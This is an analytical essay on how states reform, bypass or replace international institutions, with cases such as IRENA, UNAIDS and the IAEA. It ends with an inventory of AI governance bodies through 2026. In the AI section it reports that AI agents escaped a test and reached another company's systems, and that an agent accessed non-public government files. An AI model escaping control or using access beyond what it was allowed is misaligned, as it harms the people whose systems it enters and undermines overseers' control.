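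Whether a state keeps blocking a reform also depends on what it would lose. The United States lost little in the 2010 reform and kept its veto. A state may eventually accept a loss like that in return for something else, or because its domestic politics change. It is far less likely to approve a reform that removes its veto. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent members since 1945, and any amendment to add others requires ratification by all five.

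| Reform | What was still missing | What the blockers would lose | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF quotas and board, as of 2013 | Approval by the US Congress | Some influence, but not the US veto | Slow |
| A further shift of IMF votes, after the 2020 review | An agreed change in shares | Influence relative to China and other rising economies | Dead for now |
| New permanent seats on the Security Council | An agreed text and ratification by all five permanent members | Their exclusive status | Dead for now |
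| Extending the ITU's regulations to the internet, after Dubai | Acceptance by the 55 that refused | Arrangements they preferred | Dead for now |

An adviser can measure the trend more easily, by comparing each member's share of votes with its share of the world economy at every review to see whether the gap is closing. Both figures are necessary because a body can transfer votes to rising economies while their share of the world economy grows even faster. *Still in the woods*, a study by Vestergaard and Wade, found that rich countries' votes grew relative to their share of world GDP between 2009 and 2014 in the IMF and the World Bank, although both had promised the opposite.

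Frequent reviews are poor evidence of progress. The World Bank reviewed its shareholding again in 2025, but Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) points to the limited results of earlier reviews and criticizes the Bank for concentrating on technical adjustments. When reviews continue but the shares hardly change, the reviews may only make reform seem slow when it has in fact failed.

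It helps a government to decide in advance how long it will wait for reform. It could, for instance, plan to look for alternatives if two scheduled reviews in a row leave the shares unchanged. Without a limit, each new round of talks will seem like a reason to wait longer. The government should also check whether other members are equally impatient, because a large enough coalition can adopt a new treaty together, as most trading states did when they moved from the GATT to the WTO.

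Such a rule will sometimes be wrong. In 1984 the United States threatened to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. It paid the largest share of the budget but had one vote like every other member, and it wanted decisions to require the support of the major contributors. The other members refused, and it left. American officials expected the departure to speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999, when a new director-general took office. Any sensible deadline would have passed long before then. The United States was able to rejoin after nearly twenty years because UNESCO still existed and would take it back. A state that gives up on reform can also keep the existing institution available to it by remaining a member while it builds an alternative, as China did.

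## Founding a new body or replacing an old one

Governments that have given up on reforming an institution can found another alongside it, or close it and replace it. Both take a lot of time and money, but governments sometimes found a new body even when a suitable one seems to exist. In January 2009, 75 states met in Bonn to found the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), although the International Energy Agency (IEA) had been working on renewable energy for about three decades. Germany, Spain and Denmark, all founding members of the IEA, led the effort.

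### Capture and the renewable energy agency

These governments could have expanded the IEA's renewable energy unit instead, as Elektor's *How IRENA is reshaping the global energy architecture* points out. Van de Graaf, in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, attributes their choice to institutional capture, arguing that political actors in the three countries believed the IEA favoured the fossil fuel and nuclear industries.

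The argument is that a member that dislikes what an institution does will usually try to reform it, since leaving has serious drawbacks. But a group of states or an industry that controls how the institution distributes burdens and benefits can block reforms that would hurt it. Parties and campaigners in the dissatisfied country may then turn against the institution. Their government can win support at home by founding an alternative, and this support may matter more to it than the effort of negotiating one. Van de Graaf calls the alternative a "countervailing institution" because it is a hedge against the old one. The founder can remain a member of the old institution, as Germany remained in the IEA when it founded IRENA.

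Dissatisfied states that face anger at home will found a new body only if they can do so on their own and believe it is the best solution. The Maldives may dislike the climate regime, but they could not build a rival to it. Van de Graaf adds that the belief that an industry has captured an institution matters more than actual capture, since an institution can favour an industry for years without losing support if nobody at home notices.

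States that prefer the old institution will try to block the new one. If the new one attracts members anyway, these states come under pressure to join, because they would rather influence it than let it develop without them. IRENA's membership fits this prediction. By March 2013, 160 states had signed its treaty and 108 had ratified it, along with the European Union. The United States, which had led the founding of the IEA, joined too. But a new American president had taken office six days before the Bonn conference, and the US decision to join may reflect a change in energy policy rather than pressure from other members.

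The IEA's membership rules alone don't explain why Germany and its partners founded IRENA. Only developed countries could join the IEA, and the founders may simply have wanted a body open to everyone. But they could have proposed the same arrangement for renewables that the G8 and several emerging economies created for energy efficiency at around the same time. That partnership's secretariat was housed at the IEA, but had a separate budget and didn't answer to the IEA's governing board. Van de Graaf acknowledges that one case can make the capture argument plausible but can't establish it in general.

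Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2014), in *Your Place or Mine?*, turn the argument into a bargaining model. A dissatisfied "challenger" threatens to found a new institution, and a "defender" can respond by offering to reform the old one. The challenger founds the new institution when opposing interests have captured the old one and when the challenger faces intense domestic pressure to abandon the status quo. Surprisingly, expected support from other states does not affect how likely the challenger is to do so.

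Outside support for a new body can win the challenger a better reform without making the new body any more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the challenger would gain 6 from a new body and the defender would lose 8. Both would prefer a reform that transfers 7 from the defender to the challenger, so they agree on it. If other states promise to join the new body, the challenger might gain 9 from it and the defender might lose 11. The two would then agree on a reform that transfers about 10.

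Now suppose an industry has captured the old institution and would inflict political damage of 3 on the defender for any reform. The defender will offer at most 5, which is less than the 6 that the challenger can get by founding a new body. Outside support raises these figures to 8 and 9, so the challenger founds the new body in both cases. Pressure at home has a similar effect, because it raises what the challenger gains by leaving. The result depends on outside support changing both sides' figures by about the same amount.

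The article compares bargaining over energy, intellectual property and whaling. Whaling shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as capture. Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission in 1992, while the International Whaling Commission had a ban on commercial whaling. Whalers could describe the ban as evidence that conservationists had captured the International Whaling Commission, but conservationists could answer that it was finally doing its job. To use capture to make predictions, analysts need a measure that both sides would accept, such as the number of reform proposals that the same group of members has defeated.

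### Competition, and the cost of staying outside

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe a broader practice, competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states or other actors create an institution to challenge the rules of an existing one. They may do this because the existing institution has been captured, but deadlock is reason enough. A 1980 UN convention regulated anti-personnel mines. When talks on stricter rules stalled in the 1990s, states that wanted a total ban negotiated the Ottawa Convention separately. They could go ahead without the United States, Russia or China because each country that gives up mines makes some land safer whatever the others do.

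A competing body can also be informal. Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that officials in powerful states often choose this form to keep their freedom of action.

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber points out that the founders of a new institution can leave states outside it worse off than before. Suppose a country gains 5 a year from trade with two neighbours. The neighbours then sign an agreement that diverts trade to each other, and the first country's gain falls to 2. If joining would raise its gain to 3, it will join, even though it would prefer that the agreement didn't exist. Gruber used this argument to explain why Mexico sought free trade with the United States after Canada obtained it.

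A growing membership is therefore weak evidence that an institution benefits its members. IRENA's growth is somewhat better evidence than most, because a state that stayed out would miss some advice but would not lose access to any market. But membership of a small advisory agency is cheap, so states may have joined without expecting much from it.

### Letting existing staff design the new body

Founders must also decide who will draft the new body's rules. Staff from older organizations helped design about two-thirds of today's intergovernmental organizations. Involving them can seem unwise, since they may not want a competitor. Johnson and Urpelainen (2014), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, examine how much freedom states give these officials and why.

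The article's 2012 manuscript sets out a two-stage model. A leading state, or a coalition acting as one, first chooses between keeping the status quo, designing a new body alone, and asking existing staff for help. Designing alone is risky if the subject is complex, because the founders may build something that does not work. If they ask for help, they then decide how much discretion to give the staff. The staff may respond by putting in little effort, and the new body will then work no better than one the founders designed alone.

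Suppose the possible designs lie on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the founders' preferred design at 10. If the staff prefer −3, any change that helps one side hurts the other, and the founders can't usefully delegate. If the staff prefer 14, they will work hard anyway, and the founders can keep them under tight control.

Suppose the staff want some change, but less than the founders do. If they prefer 8, and the work would take a lot of their time and perhaps part of their own budget, the founders can secure their effort by letting them pull the design a little below 10. If the staff prefer 4, the founders have to let them pull it much further. The founders therefore give more freedom to officials who disagree with them more, which is the opposite of what theories of delegation usually predict. This holds only while the staff's expertise is worth the concession and the work is demanding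 for them. If the work demands little, the founders don't need concessions to secure their effort and will trust them less the more they disagree.

The main example is the founding of UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV and AIDS. By the early 1990s, the World Health Organization (WHO) and five other UN bodies each had an AIDS programme. The WHO alone had raised $37 million for its programme in a single year. Donors such as Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States grew tired of paying for all six, and in 1993 they called for one body to take over the work. The six secretariats opposed this, and the donors threatened to cut off their money. But a new programme would have failed without the secretariats' medical knowledge, contacts in affected countries and field staff.

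The donors gave way and let a committee of the six organizations design UNAIDS. The officials first wanted to choose the board themselves, but they settled for one with 22 seats that rotated among states, permanent seats for the six organizations, and five seats for civil society groups, which had never before had seats on a UN governing board. Nancy Johnson's *UNAIDS* (2005) dates the founding resolution to 1994 and the launch to January 1996.

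The International Energy Agency (IEA) began on friendlier terms. During the oil embargo of 1973, the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) could release oil from its stockpile only by unanimous agreement, and France and Britain refused. Changing that rule would also have required unanimity, so most members founded the IEA instead. OECD staff helped willingly because the new agency would not take over their other work, and they secured the OECD secretary-general's right to nominate its head. Thirty-five years later, Germany and its partners bypassed the IEA in much the same way by founding a new agency.

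When officials of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) planned an environmental programme for the Caribbean, they wanted more change than the United States, the leading state, did. The Reagan administration distrusted their ambitions and cut the American contribution to UNEP's budget. The officials stayed in the talks with less influence, and the 1983 convention lacked the specific targets they had wanted.

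The manuscript also tests the model on 180 randomly chosen organizations. Among the 39 that needed the least expertise, mostly forums for discussion, states had designed 64 percent without outside staff and given staff a large role in 3 percent. Among the 39 that needed the most, the figures were 23 and 21 percent. The manuscript measures the need for expertise by searching yearbook entries for words such as "satellite" and "statistics", a consistent but crude method. The data support the claim that states delegate when they need expertise, but they do not measure whether staff agreed with the founders. The evidence for the more surprising claim about disagreement comes mainly from UNAIDS.

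States that let international officials design a new body may lose some control over it. Busby (2011) reports Tana Johnson's finding that when international officials design a body with little or no input from states, states are 46 percentage points less likely to hold oversight meetings at least once a year.

### Closing a body to found its equivalent

IRENA and the IEA can exist side by side, but some institutions work well only if nearly everyone belongs to them. Two rival sets of world trade rules, for instance, would be less useful than one. States that dislike such an institution may prefer to replace it. About sixty intergovernmental organizations founded since 1900 took over the members, mandate and main functions of a predecessor.

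Replacing an institution, rather than amending its treaty, lets states avoid the vetoes that members hold over amendments. Once enough states join a new treaty and abandon the old body, the rest must choose between joining on the founders' terms and having no institution.

Pressure for change often begins when an event hurts some members more than others, and those hurt most respond by cooperating less. When Britain started to favour Commonwealth sugar in the 1940s, Cuba exceeded its export quota under the International Sugar Council and sold the surplus abroad, and world prices fell by as much as 30 percent over the next decade. If reduced cooperation hurts the institution's leading members enough, they have a reason to negotiate. When both sides in the negotiation are united, they can agree on a reform. When a few members on one side hold out for more, a united group on the other can propose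 a replacement. If neither side has a strong enough group, the old institution continues or collapses.

Three replacements followed this course, with different groups in charge.

| | Sugar, 1968 | Trade, 1995 | Wine, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body replaced | International Sugar Council | GATT | International Vine and Wine Office |
| Who led | Exporting countries | The United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada | France and other European producers |
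| Obstacle to reform | A 75 percent majority, which importers could block | Developing countries that rejected parts of the package | The United States and Britain, which wanted much looser rules |
| Way round it | Lower thresholds: 60 percent of exporters' votes and 50 percent of importers' | One package, to be accepted whole | Signatories had to agree to end the old treaty |
| Who joined | Most importers in the end, but not the United States | 76 of 128 GATT parties on the first day | 35 of 47 members signed; Britain, Canada and the United States did not |

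The trade case comes closest to Gruber's argument. Many developing countries did not intend to sign the new agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. The four leaders put these agreements into a single treaty with the tariff rules, joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO), and then withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused the package would have lost its existing access to their markets. A developing country's signature on the intellectual property rules is therefore poor evidence that it wanted them.

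Unlike the search theory of Jupille and colleagues, this account assumes that well-informed governments compare reform and replacement from the start and choose whichever promises more. There is some evidence for this in trade, where American officials had at least considered an alternative twenty years before the WTO opened. During the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, they suggested a separate "GATT-Plus" for countries willing to accept stricter rules, but dropped it when Cold War tensions made Washington less willing to pressure developing countries.

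But the sugar, trade and wine cases were selected because replacement occurred, so they illustrate the logic but don't show how often it holds. Like the satisficing threshold, "unity" also explains little unless an analyst measures it before the outcome. For example, the International Monetary Fund's 2010 reform can be counted as a success for united coalitions, since European governments needed money from emerging economies during the eurozone crisis and gave up votes to get it, but the US Congress then held it up for five years. The logic also doesn't apply where parallel bodies can work well, as with landmines.

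### How long institutions last

Of 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted an average of 23 years, and about half of them ended within two decades. These figures make it hard to argue that international institutions almost always persist.

States may keep cooperating after an international organization dies. They replaced 61 of the dead organizations with a successor and merged 40 into other bodies. The remaining 117 were about 21 percent of all organizations founded. States formally dissolved 58 of these, and another 48 lapsed, with no sign of activity for ten years or more.

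International organizations tend to end around upheavals. In the 1940s, 29 percent of existing organizations ended, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?* treats external shocks as a leading cause. Organizations with worldwide membership survived much better than regional ones, and technical and scientific bodies survived better than most. When technical bodies did end, states often gave their work to a successor, whereas security organizations more often ended without one. Larger organizations also lasted longer, but successful organizations attract members, so size may be a result of success as well as a cause of it.

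Major organizations are less likely to die than minor ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that only 21 major ones have died since 1815. The count of 561 organizations excludes bodies that other organizations founded, such as UNAIDS, so the death rate based on it may not apply to them.

Survival is a low standard, because an organization can exist without doing much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examined international economic organizations from 1950 onwards. It classified about 52 percent as alive and functioning, around 10 percent as essentially dead, and nearly 38 percent as "zombies", which still exist but show little activity. Most zombies would count as survivors in the figures above. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped convening meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency, but it resumed its activities in 2012, so counting organizations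 as dead after ten years of inactivity would have misclassified it.

Gray links an organization's vitality to whether its secretariat can attract talented staff and carry out policy with some independence. Founders can influence both by deciding how the body recruits and what its staff may do without asking permission. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its past record to tell a temporary lull from a decline. A new body has no such record, so its founders would need to write down in advance how much activity they expect.

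### Civil aviation and atomic energy

Two technology agencies, both of which people have proposed as models for AI, came out of negotiations that began with much larger plans.

Before the Second World War, the International Commission for Air Navigation administered an aviation convention that states had signed in Paris in 1919. The United States never ratified it, and the Soviet Union stayed out. The United States and several Latin American countries followed a separate convention, signed at Havana in 1928. In December 1944, 52 states signed a new convention in Chicago that led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in its permanent form in 1947. ICAO's members had to denounce the Paris and Havana conventions, so they closed the old institutions by joining the new one, much as the wine producers did in 2001.

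In Chicago, Britain wanted an international authority to regulate routes and the number of flights, while the United States, whose airlines were in the strongest position, wanted airlines to compete freely. The two could not agree, so the convention dealt with navigation, safety and technical standards and left market access largely to agreements between pairs of governments. The agreement Britain and the United States made in Bermuda in 1946 became a model for many others.

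A government that can't or won't comply with an ICAO standard may notify the organization of how its own practice differs. This flexibility made it easier for states with very different airlines and airports to belong to the same institution.

No earlier agency existed to control atomic energy. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted to ban the weapons first and to keep its veto. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,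 but the plan never took effect.

By December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. That month, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It helped members with peaceful projects and checked that they did not divert the material to military use, but it did not own the industry or limit the nuclear powers' arsenals. Its inspections became much wider only after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty began requiring its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material.

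In both cases, the founders dropped the question that most divided the major powers. This did less harm in aviation, because pairs of governments could trade landing rights while still using common safety rules. For atomic weapons, the dropped question concerned the main danger, and no set of bilateral deals could replace general control. The two agencies also attracted members in different ways. Airlines need compatible rules wherever they land, so ICAO offered an immediate benefit to any country with international flights. The IAEA's inspections are a burden for the countries that accept them, but the agency could offer help with nuclear technology in return.

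### How new bodies fail

How much a great power's absence harms a new institution depends on what that power controls. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, but other countries could standardize flights among themselves. The Baruch Plan could not work without Soviet agreement, because the Soviet Union was one of the states it had to restrain. Founders can ask how much of the problem would remain if every expected member complied and the absent state did nothing.

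Losing a powerful member later seems to be less dangerous. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organization is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave, but that the departure of a region's dominant state is associated with survival. Many such states return, often after reforms. Dominant states may be more willing to leave organizations that can manage without them, so the association doesn't show that their departure strengthens an organization.

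A new body may also duplicate the work of the old one. According to Faude and Fuß, creating IRENA led to conflicts between the overlapping institutions' rules, whereas creating the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank led to coordination. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2015), in *The International Renewable Energy Agency*, view IRENA more favourably and note that states ratified its treaty quickly.

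Fast ratification does not show that governments use what the agency produces. In *A place in the sun*, Overland and Reischl (2020) propose testing whether states draw on IRENA when they make energy policy, and warn that it could become merely symbolic if they do not. Using 639 policy documents from 16 countries, they found that IRENA had not yet fully established its niche, though it might grow quickly in importance.

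A shortage of money is the easiest problem to foresee. When IRENA was founded, Inter Press Service's *ENERGY* (2009) reported a planned staff of 120 and a budget of $25 million, which the article called modest. IRENA's core budget for 2012 was about $16 million. A body with too little money will struggle to recruit the capable staff that Gray associates with vitality. Its members may still keep it open, since few governments have much reason to seek a decision to close it.

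## Where AI rules have been placed so far

Since 2019, states have used, adapted, replaced and created international institutions to deal with AI, often doing several of these at once. By December 2026, about a dozen arrangements dealt with AI, but only two involved a new treaty.

Most earlier arrangements addressed AI in general, including its effects on privacy, discrimination and development. Frontier AI became a more urgent concern in 2026 because of accidents with agents, AI systems that use software and carry out tasks on their own. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal.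 These incidents happened during testing, before customers had the systems, so rules that cover only products on the market would not have covered them.

### Use: the ITU and the Council of Europe

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents in July 2026, with the backing of 54 governments. The focus group drafts specifications for Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards, but can't adopt standards itself. Study Group 17's items on AI agents grew from eight to 25 in a year.

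Suppose a shipping company's AI agent books space at a foreign port. The port needs to know whose agent it is, what it may agree to, and how to suspend it if something goes wrong. A standard can specify how the agent provides this information and what records it must keep. But as Biometric Update points out, governments still have to decide who must follow the standard, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are.

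This is the clearest case of Use, because members changed neither the ITU's treaty nor its voting rules. The union's 194 members include the United States and China. Its standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, which makes them less contentious than the treaty revision that split the members in 2012. Developing countries also take part, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at the study group's plenary in June came from World Bank client countries. But the rise from eight to 25 work items doesn't show that anyone has adopted the results, because a work item is only a project under way.

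The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, put its AI rules in a binding treaty. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* traces the treaty to a committee that began studying the idea in 2019. Another committee, formed in 2022, wrote the text, and the convention opened for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can use legislation, administrative action or other measures, so two countries could comply in very different ways.

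According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification. At least three of the five must come from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, but Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gives no date for the convention to take effect there. None of the ten other signatories that the database lists from Albania to Liechtenstein had ratified it.

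The European Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification would count towards the five that the Council's AI convention needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council members. Austria, Latvia and other EU member states have not signed separately. If all 27 EU members leave the convention to the Union, those three ratifications will have to come from the Council's other 19 members.

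The Council of Europe's AI convention is harder to classify than the ITU's work. The Council has produced more than 200 treaties, so making another was a normal use of its powers. But this one will have its own conference of parties, and non-members Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States have signed it. A mercury protocol to the Stockholm Convention would have raised the same difficulty. The AI convention still seems better classed as use of an existing institution, because the Council ran the negotiations under its existing rules.

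How far the convention applies to frontier AI depends largely on its exemption for research on systems that are not yet available for use. The exemption does not apply if the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments would therefore have to decide whether it covers a test in which an agent breaks into another company's computers.

### Select: clubs, summits and a bilateral channel

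Governments have taken AI to both the G7 and the G20, which existed long before AI became a subject of diplomacy. In Osaka in June 2019, G20 leaders endorsed AI principles drawn from a recommendation that the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) had adopted a month earlier. China thereby endorsed the principles through the G20, although it does not belong to the OECD.

The G7, which does not include China, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct listing eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing for risks before release and reporting incidents afterwards. The OECD runs the system through which companies report how they follow the code.

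Both groups work by consensus, and the country in the chair has considerable control over the agenda. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Libnanews (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a leading topic of the group's discussions.

Hosts have substantially shifted the focus of the AI summits. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made safety commitments. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Safety remained on the programme, but investment and development took up more of it.

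Britain started a new forum with the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley, so that summit counts as Create, though it was a minimal case with no treaty, staff or fixed membership. The later summits count as Select, because by 2024 governments could choose them from among several existing forums.

The channel between Washington and Beijing is harder to classify. After a meeting between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would have a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned to hold their next exchange by November. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, so the 2026 arrangement can be described as selecting bilateral diplomacy over the larger forums or as creating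 a new channel. It has only two members, so it falls outside Vabulas and Snidal's definition of an informal body.

An incident channel between the United States and China can be useful even if the two governments agree on no common rules. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. But the channel gives other governments no say, and either side can stop using it at any time.

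### Change: the OECD partnership and the safety institutes

Fifteen founding members, including the United States, India and the European Union, launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to bring experts and governments together. The OECD housed its secretariat from the start. In July 2024, when the partnership had 29 members, governments merged it with the OECD's work on AI. The combined partnership, which does not include China, had 44 members, made up of all 38 OECD countries and six others that take part on an equal footing.

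This was Change for the OECD, because countries outside the organization gained an equal place in its AI work, but it was closer to an ending for the original partnership. The practical difference was small because the same secretariat had been serving both.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes connects government institutes that test AI models. Ten founding members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members might run joint tests, share the results of their own evaluations and agree on how to interpret them. The statement qualifies its plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate",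 so it does not oblige members to share test results.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already renamed their own institutes that year, to the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation respectively. The network's new name covers the research and testing in its original mission but drops the word "safety".

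Renaming the network in December 2025 counts as Change if its members also narrowed the mandate from reducing risks to measuring models, because that alters a higher-order rule even without a treaty. If they still run the same joint tests for the same reasons, only the name has changed. An analyst can check by comparing the subjects of the joint tests before and after the renaming. In either case, founding the network in 2024 counts as Create.

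### Create: the UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They assess evidence on the effects and risks of AI but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss how AI should be governed.

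On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of a scientific panel on the impact of AI. The United States strongly objected, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), but its veto applies only in the Security Council.

The panel called the July escape of OpenAI's agents "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. But it can't inspect a company or order one to stop a test.

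The Dialogue does not negotiate binding decisions. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*, and its next session is due in May 2027. To build support for it, the Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December. Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, and 22 leaders have called on states to explore a stronger institution, but states have adopted neither proposal.

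These bodies count as Create because neither existed before and each has its own mandate. They could also count as Use, since the UN Charter already lets the Assembly set up subsidiary bodies. A majority of the Assembly can therefore create or later change such a body without waiting for a treaty to be ratified.

### Create: the Shanghai organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Twelve of them were Asian, including China, and ten were African. The other seven on the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil,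 Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

People from more than 100 countries attended the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the next day (Magliveras, 2026), so most of the countries represented there had not signed. But Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Georgia and Tanzania followed on 31 July (央视新闻, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). That brought the total to 37, which did not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members.

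The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is not a UN agency, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres describing WAICO as a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative.

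The agreement's broad stated aims are that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. Countries can join without meeting conditions about their political systems or values. The agreement also emphasizes helping developing countries build their own capacity and take part in writing technical standards, which could overlap with the ITU's work.

At the conference, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and the use of a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. These are China's own pledges, so they don't show what WAICO will be able to spend. They suggest that China, WAICO's main sponsor, cares more about spreading AI than about restraining frontier developers, although the aim of safe AI is compatible with both.

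Signing the agreement does not bind a state to carry it out. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, in a decision reproduced in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify, so no other signatory had done so in the sixteen weeks after the ceremony. He also spoke of WAICO as still in preparation, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). An inventory should therefore record 16 July as the date of signature, not the date the organization began work.

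Neither Xinhua's account of the founding nor the spokesman's statement gives WAICO's voting rule, its budget or the number of ratifications it needs. Any government thinking of joining should look for these clauses first. If each of the 37 July signatories had one vote, the 13 African states among them would have about a third of the total. If votes depended on financial contributions, China could have far more influence, and perhaps a veto like the one it has in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

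WAICO is the clearest case of Create in the inventory, because states signed a new treaty to found a separate organization. It is not a replacement, since no existing body has closed or lost its work to it.

### The Paris text

On 9 November 2026, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a common text on AI security after a remote meeting that President Emmanuel Macron had called. The companies promised to give information about known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. Under the text, evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

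Unlike rules for finished products, these promises could cover the stage at which the 2026 accidents happened. But Libnanews notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. If a company published nothing, other signatories could complain but would have no agreed procedure for making it comply. The text also doesn't provide for a secretariat or a voting rule.

The text is not strictly an international institution, since companies rather than states signed it. Governments did take part in the meeting, and Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the joint declaration. The arrangement would become a low-cost institution if several governments treated the promises as common rules and met regularly to review them. For now, it is best listed separately, as an arrangement without an organization. It remains open to new supporters.

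### Members, rules and absent powers

| Arrangement | Members | How it decides | Legal force | Major AI powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU work on AI agents (2026) | 194 states | Mostly consensus | Voluntary standards | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Its own members, the EU and others that sign | All parties must accept an amendment | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | China, India |
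| G20 principles (2019) | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Voluntary | None |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Seven states, with the EU taking part | Consensus | Voluntary | China, India |
| AI summits (since 2023) | Whoever the host invites | Each government decides whether to sign | Voluntary | Varies; the US and Britain did not sign in Paris |
| US-China channel (2026) | Two states | Both must agree | Political commitment | All others |
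| OECD partnership (2024) | 44 at the merger | Consensus | Recommendations | China |
| Network of testing institutes (2024, renamed 2025) | Ten at launch | Agreement among members | None | China, India |
| UN panel and Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts; all UN members | The General Assembly can decide by majority | None | None, but the US opposed the panel's appointment |
| WAICO (signed 2026) | 38 founding members | No voting rule in the announcements cited above | Treaty awaiting ratifications | US, EU, Britain, Japan, India |
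| Paris text (2026) | Seven companies, with government support | Each company decides whether to sign | Voluntary | No American or Chinese government support reported |

The United States and China are home to most developers of frontier AI. Both belong to the ITU, the UN and the G20, and they have their own bilateral channel, but the AI rules and advice from these bodies are voluntary. The two new treaties could create binding duties, but neither has the backing of both countries. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's convention, which China has not signed, and China has ratified the WAICO agreement, which the United States has not joined.

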